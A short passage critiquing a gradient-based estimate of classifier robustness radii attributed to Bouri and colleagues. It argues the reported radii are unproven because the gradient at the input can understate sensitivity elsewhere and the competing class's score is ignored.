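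The radii behind these figures are not proven either. The formula divides the margin by a sensitivity term, which Bouri and colleagues approximate from gradients instead of bounding. Part of the formula uses the classifier's gradient at the original input, although the gradient may be larger elsewhere in the region. If the margin were 1 − z³, for example, the gradient at z = 0 would be zero, and dividing by it would give an unlimited radius even though the label changes just beyond z = 1.

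The formula also bounds only how far the predicted class's score can fall and does not account for how far the other class's score can rise. If the two scores change equally fast in opposite directions, the margin shrinks at twice the rate used in the formula, and the true radius is half the reported one.
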